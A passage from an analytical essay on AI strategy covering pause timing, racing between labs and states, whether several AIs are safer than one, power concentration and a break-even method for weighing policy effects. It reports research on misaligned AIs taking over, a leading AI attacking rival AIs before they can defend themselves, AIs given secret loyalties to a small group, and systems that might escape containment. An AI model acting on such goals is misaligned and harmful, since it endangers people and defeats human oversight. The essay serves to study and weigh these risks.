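where *m*₀ is the annual death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19 percent. If safety work halves it each year, the best wait is about four years. But if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the model recommends launching immediately, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

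A more detailed version assumes that safety progress is moderate before AGI exists, very fast for some weeks or months afterwards while researchers study the real system, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of the scenarios it is worth bringing AGI forward, so time before takeoff has a negative weight.

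This seems to conflict with Gan's finding that late pauses do harm. One reason is the burst of safety progress, which is much sharper than anything in Gan's model. Another is that the two pauses stop different things. Gan assumes that the strongest model stays in use and goes on creating state hazard, while Bostrom has in mind a system that researchers study under controlled conditions before anyone deploys it at scale. A late pause is much more attractive if developers can keep the new system contained than if it might escape or someone might steal it.

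Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could be worse than none. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. A pause that exempted national security could push AI into military projects, and one that covered only some countries could move the work to less careful developers. A pause could also build up an overhang or become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses some of its own lead for safety, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The paper does not recommend a particular policy.

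### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead!*) objects that this analysis leaves out most of what is at stake. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and many people alive today care about that. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for others alive now. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95 percent risk of death for a chance to live a thousand years.

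Bostrom acknowledges that the paper sets future generations aside, so this is an objection to the choice of question more than to the calculation. But the choice greatly affects the answer. Suppose the aim is to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and other dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of causing extinction each year until superintelligence removes them. If AI risk again starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 38 years instead of nine. Deaths from old age are no longer a reason to hurry, so only the other dangers limit the wait.

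Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers take such a risk. This would give time before takeoff a value that none of the models include, because people need time to understand the choice and make it.

### Where effort goes furthest

A Forethought note considers whether people who want AI to go well should concentrate on scenarios with short timelines. It estimates how good the future would be if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045 and an AI takeover did not happen. The two people who made the estimates valued the 2035 scenario about 30 to 50 percent above the 2027 one and 55 to 90 percent above the 2045 one. Short timelines do worse mainly because a few people are more likely to seize power, and long ones because authoritarian governments are likely to have more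 influence.

The estimates are rough, and Forethought says their order could have been reversed if it had made them on a different day. They do suggest that the value of delay may not keep growing, so the first eight years of delay could be worth having even if the next ten are not.

The note's advice depends on the kind of work. People who can start reducing takeover risk immediately may achieve most if timelines are short, while funders may do better with timelines of about ten years, because they need time to build organisations. This advice is about how to use effort in a given scenario. It doesn't show that short timelines are desirable, just as an epidemic isn't desirable because a doctor may save more lives during it.

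Forethought also expects longer timelines to come with a slower takeoff, which is the reverse of Altman's argument. Both could be right. If AI is harder to improve than people think, it will arrive later and then improve more slowly, so evidence that timelines are naturally long is a reason to expect a slow takeoff. But a government that delays AI by law does not make it harder to improve, so the delay is not a reason to expect a slow takeoff.

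### Choosing the weights

The table shows which beliefs support each weight. "Early" and "late" refer to how dangerous the models in use are rather than to fixed dates, because the length of takeoff is very uncertain.

| Extra month | Large weight | Small weight | Negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before takeoff | Research on current models will still apply to much stronger ones, or laws and treaties need years of preparation. | Current research will soon be obsolete, and governments will act only when the danger is obvious. | Safety work achieves little while other dangers build up, or earlier benefits for people now alive matter more than the safety gained. |
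| Early in takeoff | The models are useful for safety research but not yet very dangerous, and labs give that research plenty of compute. | Labs spend the month serving customers, or most of the useful safety work is already complete. | Safety research achieves almost nothing, and slower progress only prolongs exposure. |
| Late in takeoff | Developers can contain the strongest models while they study them, or the danger will continue after takeoff. | Researchers have already made the easy safety gains, and the models are well contained. | Dangerous models are already in wide use, and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to protect. |

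## Judging whether more competitors make the outcome safer

The two officials also disagreed about whether a second country at the frontier would prevent domination or make both sides less careful. It could do both, because the number of competitors affects four dangers. Developers in a race may skip precautions and build a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals they did not intend. A misaligned AI may take over, which depends partly on whether other AIs can stop it. A small group of people may use an AI that obeys them to seize power. Rival states may go to war.

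The effect on safety also depends on who the extra competitor is. A fourth American lab makes the commercial race more crowded but hardly changes the chance of war with China. A second country limits what any one government can do, but it also gives each government a rival to fear.

### Why racing developers take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e* between 0 (they do not care who wins) and 1 (they think a rival's success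 would be as bad as a disaster).

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster with *n* teams is

1 − μ / (*e* × *n*)

or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of disaster and five have an 80 percent chance. With half the enmity, two teams take full precautions, while five still have a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams, so building trust between labs could be an alternative to merging them.

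More information makes this race more dangerous. If two fully hostile teams can see each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent. The more capable team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by *e*. If it took more precautions, the other team would benefit from cutting its own and overtaking it. A larger lead therefore makes the winner safer, and extra teams increase the risk partly because they tend to narrow the gap between the top two.

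Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four opponents than against one. With μ at 1, where capability matters less, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent.

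Racing can also divert money and staff from safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

Their model has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI, even allowing for the danger. With more firms than that, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

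The effect of extra resources on safety also changes at this critical number of firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI more dangerous if there are more firms than the critical number, but safer if there are few, because they use some of the extra resources for safety. A limit on compute in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

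Gan extends the takeoff model to several labs, each with its own compute, and gives two reasons they go too fast. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's future profits, but each lab considers only its own when choosing its speed. Labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The table compares racing labs with labs under a common rule, which sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

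| Labs | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11 percent | 27.7 months | 53 percent |
| Three, racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four or five, racing | 95 percent | 14.6 months | 81 percent |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

Gan chose the value of a head start to make three labs take 18 months, so the gap between 18 and 69 months doesn't measure how much racing speeds up AI. The labs' payoff also leaves out revenue from customers during takeoff, so they lose little by waiting. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, its best version would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

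Racing can also undo some of the benefit of safety work. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model, if all three labs raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. It would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set their pace.

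Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about numbers: two competitors are usually the worst case. Each player decides how much freedom to give its AI. A freer AI is more useful in the competition, but beyond some unknown level of freedom it destroys everyone. The temptation to allow more freedom is proportional to

(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π))

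where *N* is the number of players and π is what winning is worth to the most eager of them, relative to the loss from a catastrophe. If π is 0.5, the temptation is 0.10 with two players, 0.07 with five and 0.04 with ten. In a crowded field, a slightly stronger AI is less likely to change who wins. If winning is worth more than avoiding catastrophe (π above 1), a third player makes things worse, but a large enough field still reduces the temptation.

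Polborn worked on both this model and the one in which fragmentation increases risk, and the models' assumptions explain much of why their results differ. In the 2025 model, all the AIs become dangerous at the same level of freedom, so a tenth AI adds no danger unless it is freer than the other nine. If each project could instead fail in its own way, every new project would add danger even if nobody became more reckless.

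The models' results are more consistent for the second competitor than for later ones. A single developer would take full precautions in Armstrong and colleagues' example, choose a safer level of freedom in Polborn's model, and move at the common rule's pace in Gan's. Going from one competitor to two therefore does more harm than going from three to four, so it would be a mistake to weight every extra competitor equally.

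### When rivals slow down by themselves

In those models, each developer chooses its speed or safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In the model, safety research advances steadily whatever the firms do. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen only if capabilities move ahead of safety research, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

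If the hazard is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and both firms hold back when capabilities reach the level that safety research can handle. A firm that went further would endanger its own profits, and its rival would race to catch up. At intermediate hazard levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Racing may benefit firms even when the hazard looks high to the public. Suppose that two firms' profits each grow by 1 percent a month if both race, and that safety research advances half as fast as capabilities could. If both firms slow down to match safety research, their profits grow by 0.5 percent a month without danger. Both therefore do better by racing if the hazard is constant and below 0.5 percent a month. A hazard just under that limit means nearly a 6 percent chance of disaster every year.

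Firms would be more willing to slow down if they also had to pay for the harm to everyone else. *The Suicide Region* (2025) goes further and concludes that a race to AGI stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin. It also calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. Liability is less useful against extinction because nobody would be left to collect the payment.

Firms may also wait for a rival to take the first risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to deploy an AI immediately or test it first. Deployment reveals whether the AI is safe, and the other firm learns from this because the two AIs are likely to have similar flaws. As the probability of danger rises, the firms go from deploying too early to deploying too little, compared with what a single owner of both would choose. If danger is likely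 enough, neither firm deploys at first, and a single owner would make the same choice.

Similar technology makes early deployment more tempting as well as more informative. A head start in the market is valuable only if the rival's product also turns out to be safe, which is more likely when the two products are similar. The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe AI, so it fits faulty commercial products better than an AI that might escape.

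Openness could remove the race. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would raise the danger from a frontier they all shared. Gan finds that the labs would then choose the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. They may narrow leads without eliminating them, which would create the close race that worried Bostrom.

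### Whether several AIs are safer than one

These models mostly concern how careful developers are. In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask what happens after superintelligent AIs exist. They imagine that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome, but if a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be aligned.

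Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the large population is probably safer, because humanity would have some powerful advocates. Even if most AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Their argument depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect everyone. The table assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Situation | Each AI has a 10 percent chance of alignment | 50 percent | 90 percent |
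|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| Ten AIs, one aligned AI is enough | 65 percent | 99.9 percent | almost 100 percent |
| Ten AIs, at least half must be aligned | 0.2 percent | 62 percent | almost 100 percent |
| Ten AIs, all must be aligned | almost 0 | 0.1 percent | 35 percent |

If each AI independently has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, ten AIs are safer than one only if one or two aligned AIs are enough for a good outcome. If three are necessary, the chance of a good outcome with ten AIs is 7 percent. The number required depends on whether attack is easier than defence. An aligned AI might find and disable dangerous systems before they could do much harm, but a single misaligned AI might release an engineered pandemic that nine aligned ones could not stop.

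It is also doubtful that whether one AI is aligned is independent of whether the others are. Labs use similar training methods and learn from one another, so a flaw in one system may well affect all of them. In the extreme case, the ten AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, so ten are no safer than one. Diversity of methods may therefore matter more than the number of labs.

The comparison also has to account for racing. Suppose a single careful lab would have a 50 percent chance of aligning its AI, while ten labs hurried by competition would each have a 10 percent chance. If one aligned AI is enough for a good outcome, the ten labs are the better choice, with a 65 percent chance of success. If at least two of the ten must succeed, their chance falls to 26 percent and the single lab is better.

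Several AIs may not remain several for long. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and it succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far behind the second AI is. With a lag of six months and two months to prepare a defence, the second AI survives an attack that takes nine months to prepare but not one that takes a month. Takeoff length does not appear in the formula, because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff and so the gap between them stays the same. A faster takeoff could still matter if it produced AIs that could prepare attacks more quickly.

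This model and Armstrong and colleagues' race model have opposite implications for long leads. A long lead allows the front-runner to be careful, but it also allows the front-runner's AI to eliminate rivals before they can defend themselves. A long lead is therefore an advantage if the leading lab is likely to use its time well, but it removes the main protection against the lab's AI if that AI may be misaligned however careful the lab is.

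Another drawback of having many AIs, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note, is that people could die in a long conflict between them. They prefer many AIs only tentatively, and accept that if such conflict were likely enough, humanity might be safer taking a single gamble on one AI.

### Whether anyone could check the winner

Even if alignment is solved, people could still use AI to seize power. An AI that does what its developers want would be very useful to a company head or president who wanted to stay in power permanently. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats this risk as the main reason not to merge the Western labs.

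Merging AI labs into a single project would concentrate power. The project would have more resources than any separate lab, and no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI. And it would probably work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent institutions able to object.

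Forethought worries that these conditions would make a coup easier. The people in charge could keep the most advanced systems to themselves or give them secret loyalties (hidden biases towards the interests of their developers or a small group). If there were several labs, more outside experts could discover this, and a would-be dictator would face rivals with comparable AI.

A single project could have safeguards, such as limits on its legal powers or a requirement to let many companies sell access to its models. Forethought doubts these safeguards would be as reliable as competition. A monopoly can ignore a rule once it is powerful enough, whereas a lab with rivals loses customers if it refuses to sell good models.

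The effect of a merger on racing is less clear. It would reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation might have much of the same effect. Competing labs also have some reasons to publish safety research and examine each other's products. Pooling compute could increase the US lead over China and so allow the US to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and pausing might be politically difficult for a project set up to beat China.

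A merger's effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project could have better protection, and fewer separate systems means fewer places to attack. If spies had a one-in-four chance of stealing from each of three labs, and the attempts were independent, they would have a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But a single project would be a more attractive target, and thieves would probably make more serious attempts on it. A successful theft might also add a competitor, undoing the merger's reduction in the number of competitors.

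Forethought judges the overall effect of centralising to be very unclear, but probably bad on balance because it concentrates power. This judgement rests on expecting regulation to handle most of the racing between Western labs. If that regulation is likely to fail, the benefits of a merger deserve more weight. The argument also supports keeping a second lab more strongly than adding a fifth, since a few capable rivals may be enough to expose wrongdoing.

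### War between the competitors

A war over AI requires at least two powers, so in principle a world with one dominant power avoids it. But the danger may be greatest while one power is becoming dominant. A state that expects a rival to gain a permanent advantage has a reason to attack the rival or try to slow it down before that happens. Forethought gives a Chinese blockade of Taiwan as one possible response to a US merger.

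Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could make war more likely. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and both may expect to win. Each may also fear that AI will let the other find its nuclear submarines or build impenetrable missile defences, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, but Rendall and colleagues point out that even a mistaken fear could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

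A race also encourages governments to let AI make military decisions, because people decide more slowly. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and a weaker state losing ground might want a similar system. But AI could also make peace more secure, for example by helping to verify arms control agreements.

These arguments are stronger against an intense race between states than against having two states at the frontier. Two countries that can inspect each other's data centres and expect to remain about equally capable have less to fear than two that each suspect the other is about to pull ahead. An extra country is therefore more dangerous when takeoff is fast and the balance of power could change within months.

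### The beliefs that decide the weight

How to weigh the number of competitors depends on beliefs about alignment, mainly on how much a lab's care would help. If alignment is easy, racing does little harm and the greater danger is that people misuse obedient AI, so more competitors are better. If alignment is difficult but a careful lab could achieve it with time, fewer are better, because a lab under less pressure can take that time. If alignment depends largely on luck, more competitors are better only if their AIs would be different enough to fail independently and a few aligned ones could hold off the rest. But if one misaligned AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional competitor adds to the danger.

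Trust in the leader matters because a lead makes the outcome safer only if the leading lab uses it for safety. Someone who expects that lab to slow down near dangerous capabilities, and to accept outside control afterwards, should give additional competitors a negative weight. If they instead expect it to use its lead to dominate, they should give at least the second competitor a positive weight, even if that means some extra racing.

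The chance of war matters most when the additional competitor is a state. If a second state would probably lead to a stable balance, it can protect people in both countries and elsewhere from domination, which supports a positive weight. If it would make either side likely to strike first, the weight is negative, possibly even for someone who wants many labs within each country.

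## Adding up the effects and finding where the sign changes

*How to think about slowing AI*, an essay written for a debate on pausing AI, argues that a short US moratorium would be bad because it would delay dangerous AI slightly but then speed up progress, bring more labs to the frontier and leave less careful labs in the lead. A commenter replied that a moratorium would probably be good, because the critical period had already begun and a US rule could lead to an international treaty. Neither put numbers on the effects, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters to the disagreement. Writing the effects as a sum makes this easier to see.

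### The procedure

1. Fix the baseline. Describe what would happen without the measure, including what companies and governments would do anyway.
2. Write each shift in its own unit: months of delay before takeoff, months added to or taken from takeoff, and extra competitors at the frontier.
3. Attach a weight to each shift. All the weights must use the same measure of the outcome, such as percentage points of catastrophe risk.
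4. Multiply each shift by its weight and add the results. Then add any interactions, which arise when one shift changes the weight of another quantity.
5. Take the most disputed weight and find the value at which the total is zero. This is the break-even weight.
6. Test the answer by changing the other inputs, first one at a time and then together.

For the three quantities here, the sum is

Δ*R* = *a* × *d* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *n* + *I*

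Δ*R* is the change in catastrophe risk, so the intervention helps if Δ*R* is negative. The three shifts are the months of delay before takeoff (*d*), the change in takeoff length in months (*t*) and the number of extra competitors (*n*). Their weights are *a*, *b* and *c*, in percentage points of risk per month for *a* and *b* and per competitor for *c*. If extra time makes people safer, *a* and *b* are negative. *I* is the sum of the interactions.

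Ordinary forecasts may not be enough to estimate the shifts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker given a 20 percent forecast of some event learns little about whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend asking forecasters how their timelines would differ under different policies.

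### An invented example

Suppose a rule delays AI by 12 months, shortens takeoff from 18 months to 12 and adds two competitors. Suppose also that each month of delay lowers catastrophe risk by 0.3 points, and each extra month of takeoff lowers it by 0.5. These and all later figures for this rule are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Effect | Shift | Weight | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before takeoff | 12 months more | −0.3 points per month | −3.6 points |
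| Time during takeoff | 6 months less | −0.5 points per month | +3.0 points |
| Total before counting competitors | | | −0.6 points |

The rule lowers risk by 0.6 points before competitors are counted. With two extra competitors, it breaks even if each adds 0.3 points of risk and is harmful if each adds more. People who disagree about how much risk each competitor adds therefore only have to decide whether it is more or less than 0.3 points.

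Governments already use this test for ordinary spending. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) calls the break-even figure a switching value and calculates it for an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million. The project stops being worthwhile if that cost reaches about £2.58 million, so someone who doubts the estimate can ask whether a 29 percent overrun is likely.

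The time effects in the invented example have their own break-even point. The rule adds 12 months before takeoff but removes six months during it, so these effects cancel if a month during takeoff is worth twice as much as a month before it. Someone who isn't confident in either weight may still have a view about their ratio.

The break-even weight for competitors depends on the other two weights. The table shows how much risk each extra competitor could add before the rule became harmful.

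| A month before takeoff removes | A month of takeoff removes 0.3 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.3 points | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 points | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Where the break-even weight is negative, the rule helps only if extra competitors make the world safer. Changing the value of a month before takeoff by 0.1 points moves the break-even weight by 0.6. The original answer of 0.3 is this fragile because the rule's small net benefit is the difference between two much larger effects. If the benefit of delay were 10 percent smaller and the harm from a shorter takeoff 10 percent larger, the net benefit would disappear.

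By contrast, when HM Treasury raises the equipment costs of its imaginary project by 40 percent, the project's net value falls from £582,000 to £432,000, still well above zero. More research on equipment costs would therefore be unlikely to change the decision about that project, whereas better estimates of either time effect could change the decision about the AI rule.

### When one effect changes the value of another

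So far we have assumed that a month of takeoff is equally useful regardless of the number of competitors. But labs under more pressure may use the time less carefully. Suppose the two extra competitors cut the value of a takeoff month from 0.5 points to 0.3.

Without the rule, 18 months of takeoff at 0.5 points per month give 9.0 points of protection. With the rule, 12 months at 0.3 points per month give 3.6, a loss of 5.4 points. The 3.6 points gained from delay no longer make up for this loss, so the rule adds 1.8 points of risk, before counting any direct effect of the competitors, such as a greater chance of war.

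In the formula, the interaction *I* is the 0.2-point fall in the value of a month times the 12 remaining months, or 2.4 points. It is large because it affects every remaining month of takeoff, whereas the original calculation included only the six lost months. Even a fall from 0.5 to 0.45 would cancel the rule's benefit. After the full fall to 0.3, the rule would break even only if each extra competitor directly removed 0.9 points of risk, for example by making it harder for anyone to seize power.

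One shift can also change the size of another. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* describes several ways a faster takeoff could concentrate AI in fewer hands. Followers may be unable to copy the leader quickly enough, and labs may gain more by keeping discoveries for their own research than by selling them. If the faster takeoff meant only one extra competitor instead of two, the original break-even weight would rise from 0.3 to 0.6. This effect belongs in the estimate of *n* because it changes the number of competitors, not the harm each one does.

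### Errors that can reverse the answer

It is easy to count the same months twice, because "delay" can refer to the start of takeoff or its end. *How to think about slowing AI* lists both the time until critical systems are deployed and the length of "crunch time", the period shortly before deployment. The first period includes the second, so a month of crunch time counts toward both.

In the invented example, takeoff starts 12 months later but ends only six months later. Someone who measures delay at the end would credit the rule with six months, worth 1.8 points. If they then subtracted the full 3.0 points for the shorter takeoff, the rule would appear to add 1.2 points of risk. But the smaller delay already accounts for the six lost months, so they should subtract only the extra value of a takeoff month over an ordinary one. That is 0.2 points per month, or 1.2 points in total, which gives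 the original net benefit of 0.6. They can catch the mistake by checking on a timeline that the months gained minus the months lost equal the change in the date when takeoff ends.

The harm from racing can also be counted twice. An estimate of the harm from extra competitors may already include the harm from labs using their time poorly under pressure. If so, adding the interaction counts that harm again.

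Another mistake is to compare the measure with a world that no government can choose. The essay's first scenario, which it rates as great, is "magic uniform slowing of all dangerous AI", and almost any real rule would look bad beside that. The opposite mistake is to assume that nobody will respond to danger without the measure, which makes the measure look too good. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* calls this sleepwalk bias, and says it often comes from mistaking a warning about what will happen without countermeasures for a prediction. One way to check a baseline is to ask who would have to do what for it to happen, and why they would.

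If companies would have slowed down for four months anyway, the rule in the example adds only eight months of delay. With the same effect on takeoff, it would raise risk by 0.6 points instead of lowering it by 0.6. If one of the two extra competitors would have reached the frontier anyway, attributing both to the rule would make it look worse than it is.

The other two errors come from combining people's opinions. Suppose one group of experts thinks alignment requires care, so they value time during takeoff and fear competitors. Another group worries mainly about people seizing power, so they value takeoff time less and want more competitors. The table leaves out the interaction and keeps the value of a month before takeoff at 0.3 points.

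| View | A takeoff month removes | Each extra competitor | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment takes care | 0.8 points | adds 1 point | +3.2 points |
| People seizing power is the main danger | 0.2 points | removes 1 point | −4.4 points |
| Mixture | 0.8 points | removes 1 point | −0.8 points |
| Mixture | 0.2 points | adds 1 point | −0.4 points |

An analyst who treats the weights as independent gives the two mixtures as much probability as the two views people actually hold. Half the results are then small benefits, which makes the rule look less risky than it is. Combinations that describe beliefs hardly anyone holds are a sign of this mistake.

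Treating related inputs as independent can also change the average when the calculation multiplies them. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two inputs rise and fall together. Suppose the rule shortens takeoff by three or nine months, and a month of takeoff is worth 0.2 or 0.8 points, with both values of each input equally likely. If the inputs are independent, the average loss is 3.0 points. If the larger reduction always occurs with the higher value, the average loss is 3.9 points. The rule's net effect before counting competitors then changes from a benefit of 0.6 points to a harm of 0.3.

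Averaging across the two groups of experts again gives a benefit of 0.6 points, which looks like agreement on a small effect even though one group expects serious harm and the other a large benefit. Someone who finds the two views equally likely and has to decide at once can still use the average. But it doesn't show how valuable it would be to find out which group is right. If the decision-maker could find out first, and adopt the rule only if it helped, the expected benefit would rise from 0.6 to 2.2 points.

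Such wide disagreements are common in this field. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* says that two experts may put the same probability at 15 and 80 percent, and that any expected value based on combining such answers is of doubtful credibility. It is therefore better to give a separate total for each view before averaging. Sarma and colleagues add that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

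### What formal models and scenarios add

Linked beliefs are difficult to track by hand. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a map of the main disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and how they depend on each other. The map covers routes to advanced AI, how quickly it might improve, which safety research might help and how things might go wrong. Someone who changes their mind about how hard it is to improve AI can trace how that affects takeoff speed and, in turn, the number of competitors. Tracing these effects makes it harder to choose weights that contradict each other.

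*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* quantifies part of this work. Its model multiplies six probabilities from a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, and users can enter their own estimates or compare those of expert reviewers. The model treats the six inputs as independent, though the paper acknowledges that they probably are not, so software does not by itself prevent this error.

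When adding up expected effects, the average is the right figure to use, because the median can mislead. Carlsmith's six estimates imply a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. As the modellers add uncertainty about each estimate, the average hardly changes, because a few very high results balance the many low ones, but the median falls to about 0.75 percent. That fall doesn't mean that knowing less makes the world safer. If the model instead listed six things that must all go right, more uncertainty would make the median risk rise.

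A model may be most useful for focusing an argument on particular assumptions. The same article describes a decades-long dispute among environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, aims and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on a plan. This is encouraging, but the platforms already existed, while many disagreements about AI concern systems that nobody has built.

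Building such models takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025), a thesis, presents a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into networks of linked probabilities, so that people can compare worldviews and policies. The thesis argues in its *Discussion* chapter that an explicit model of the main effects, with known limitations, is often more useful than an informal attempt to capture every dependency. That is a good reason to start with the simple sum and add only the interactions that could change its sign.

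Scenarios are another way to vary several assumptions together. For its first set of AI scenarios, the UK's Government Office for Science chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set and uses six uncertainties, including AI capability, how concentrated frontier development is, and how far countries cooperate. The scenarios leave out any UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them.

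The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations, and discarded those that seemed inconsistent, such as an arms race between the US and China in which AI cannot automate AI research. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the resulting five scenarios and places them on two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated development is.

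One of these scenarios shows why the weight on competitors may depend on how capable AI is. In it, AI progress slows and open models spread widely. In one ending, capabilities stay modest and people benefit from cheap, local AI with little harm. In the other, a much more capable open model appears, a research group removes its safeguards, and hackers use it to attack businesses and governments.

An analyst can repeat the sum for each scenario, with a new baseline, new shifts and new weights. A measure that helps in all of them is a safer choice than one that helps only in the scenario its supporters expect. But the share of scenarios in which a measure helps does not give the probability that it will help, because neither organisation says how likely its scenarios are, and the Centre for Future Generations left out some plausible combinations that were less useful to policymakers.

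### When not to trust the sum

The sum assumes that each month or competitor has the same effect as the last, which is reasonable only for small changes. A hundred months of delay at 0.3 points each would remove 30 points of risk, which is impossible if the risk started at 20 percent. A model like Gan's, in which each month of safety research removes a fraction of the remaining risk, is better for large changes.

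Large interventions can also change the conditions under which the analyst estimated the weights. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials not to count changes in GDP when they compare options, partly because most proposals are too small to noticeably affect the economy. But a rule that changed which country led in AI could affect trade, military plans and other governments' policies, so the old weights might no longer apply.

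An average weight per month can also hide thresholds. *How to think about slowing AI* rates strong US regulation as good, but says it would probably do more harm than good if labs outside its reach took over the frontier. The month in which the US loses its lead may matter far more than the months before it, so it is better to calculate each case separately. Suppose a regulation lowers risk by 3 points if the US keeps its lead and raises it by 6 points if it does not. The regulation then breaks even when the chance of losing the lead is one in three, and the debate can focus on how likely that loss is.

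The weights may also go out of date as AI improves. Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which developments should prompt a reassessment, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either could mean that time previously counted as coming before takeoff is now part of it.

Finally, a measure can make later measures more or less likely. The commenter who defended a US moratorium saw it as a step towards a treaty, while Bostrom warned that an early pause could make people unwilling to pause again. Suppose a treaty would lower catastrophe risk by 10 percentage points. Raising the chance of a treaty by six points would then lower risk by another 0.6 points, which equals the invented rule's net benefit before counting competitors, and lowering the chance by six points would cancel that benefit.

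## Assessing controls on AI chip exports

Since October 2022 the US has limited which AI chips companies can sell to China. These controls mainly slow China, which is behind, while a halt to American training runs would slow the US, which leads. The first very capable AI would still probably come from an American lab at about the same date. The effect on risk therefore depends largely on what the US does with a longer lead and how China responds.

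### What the controls cover

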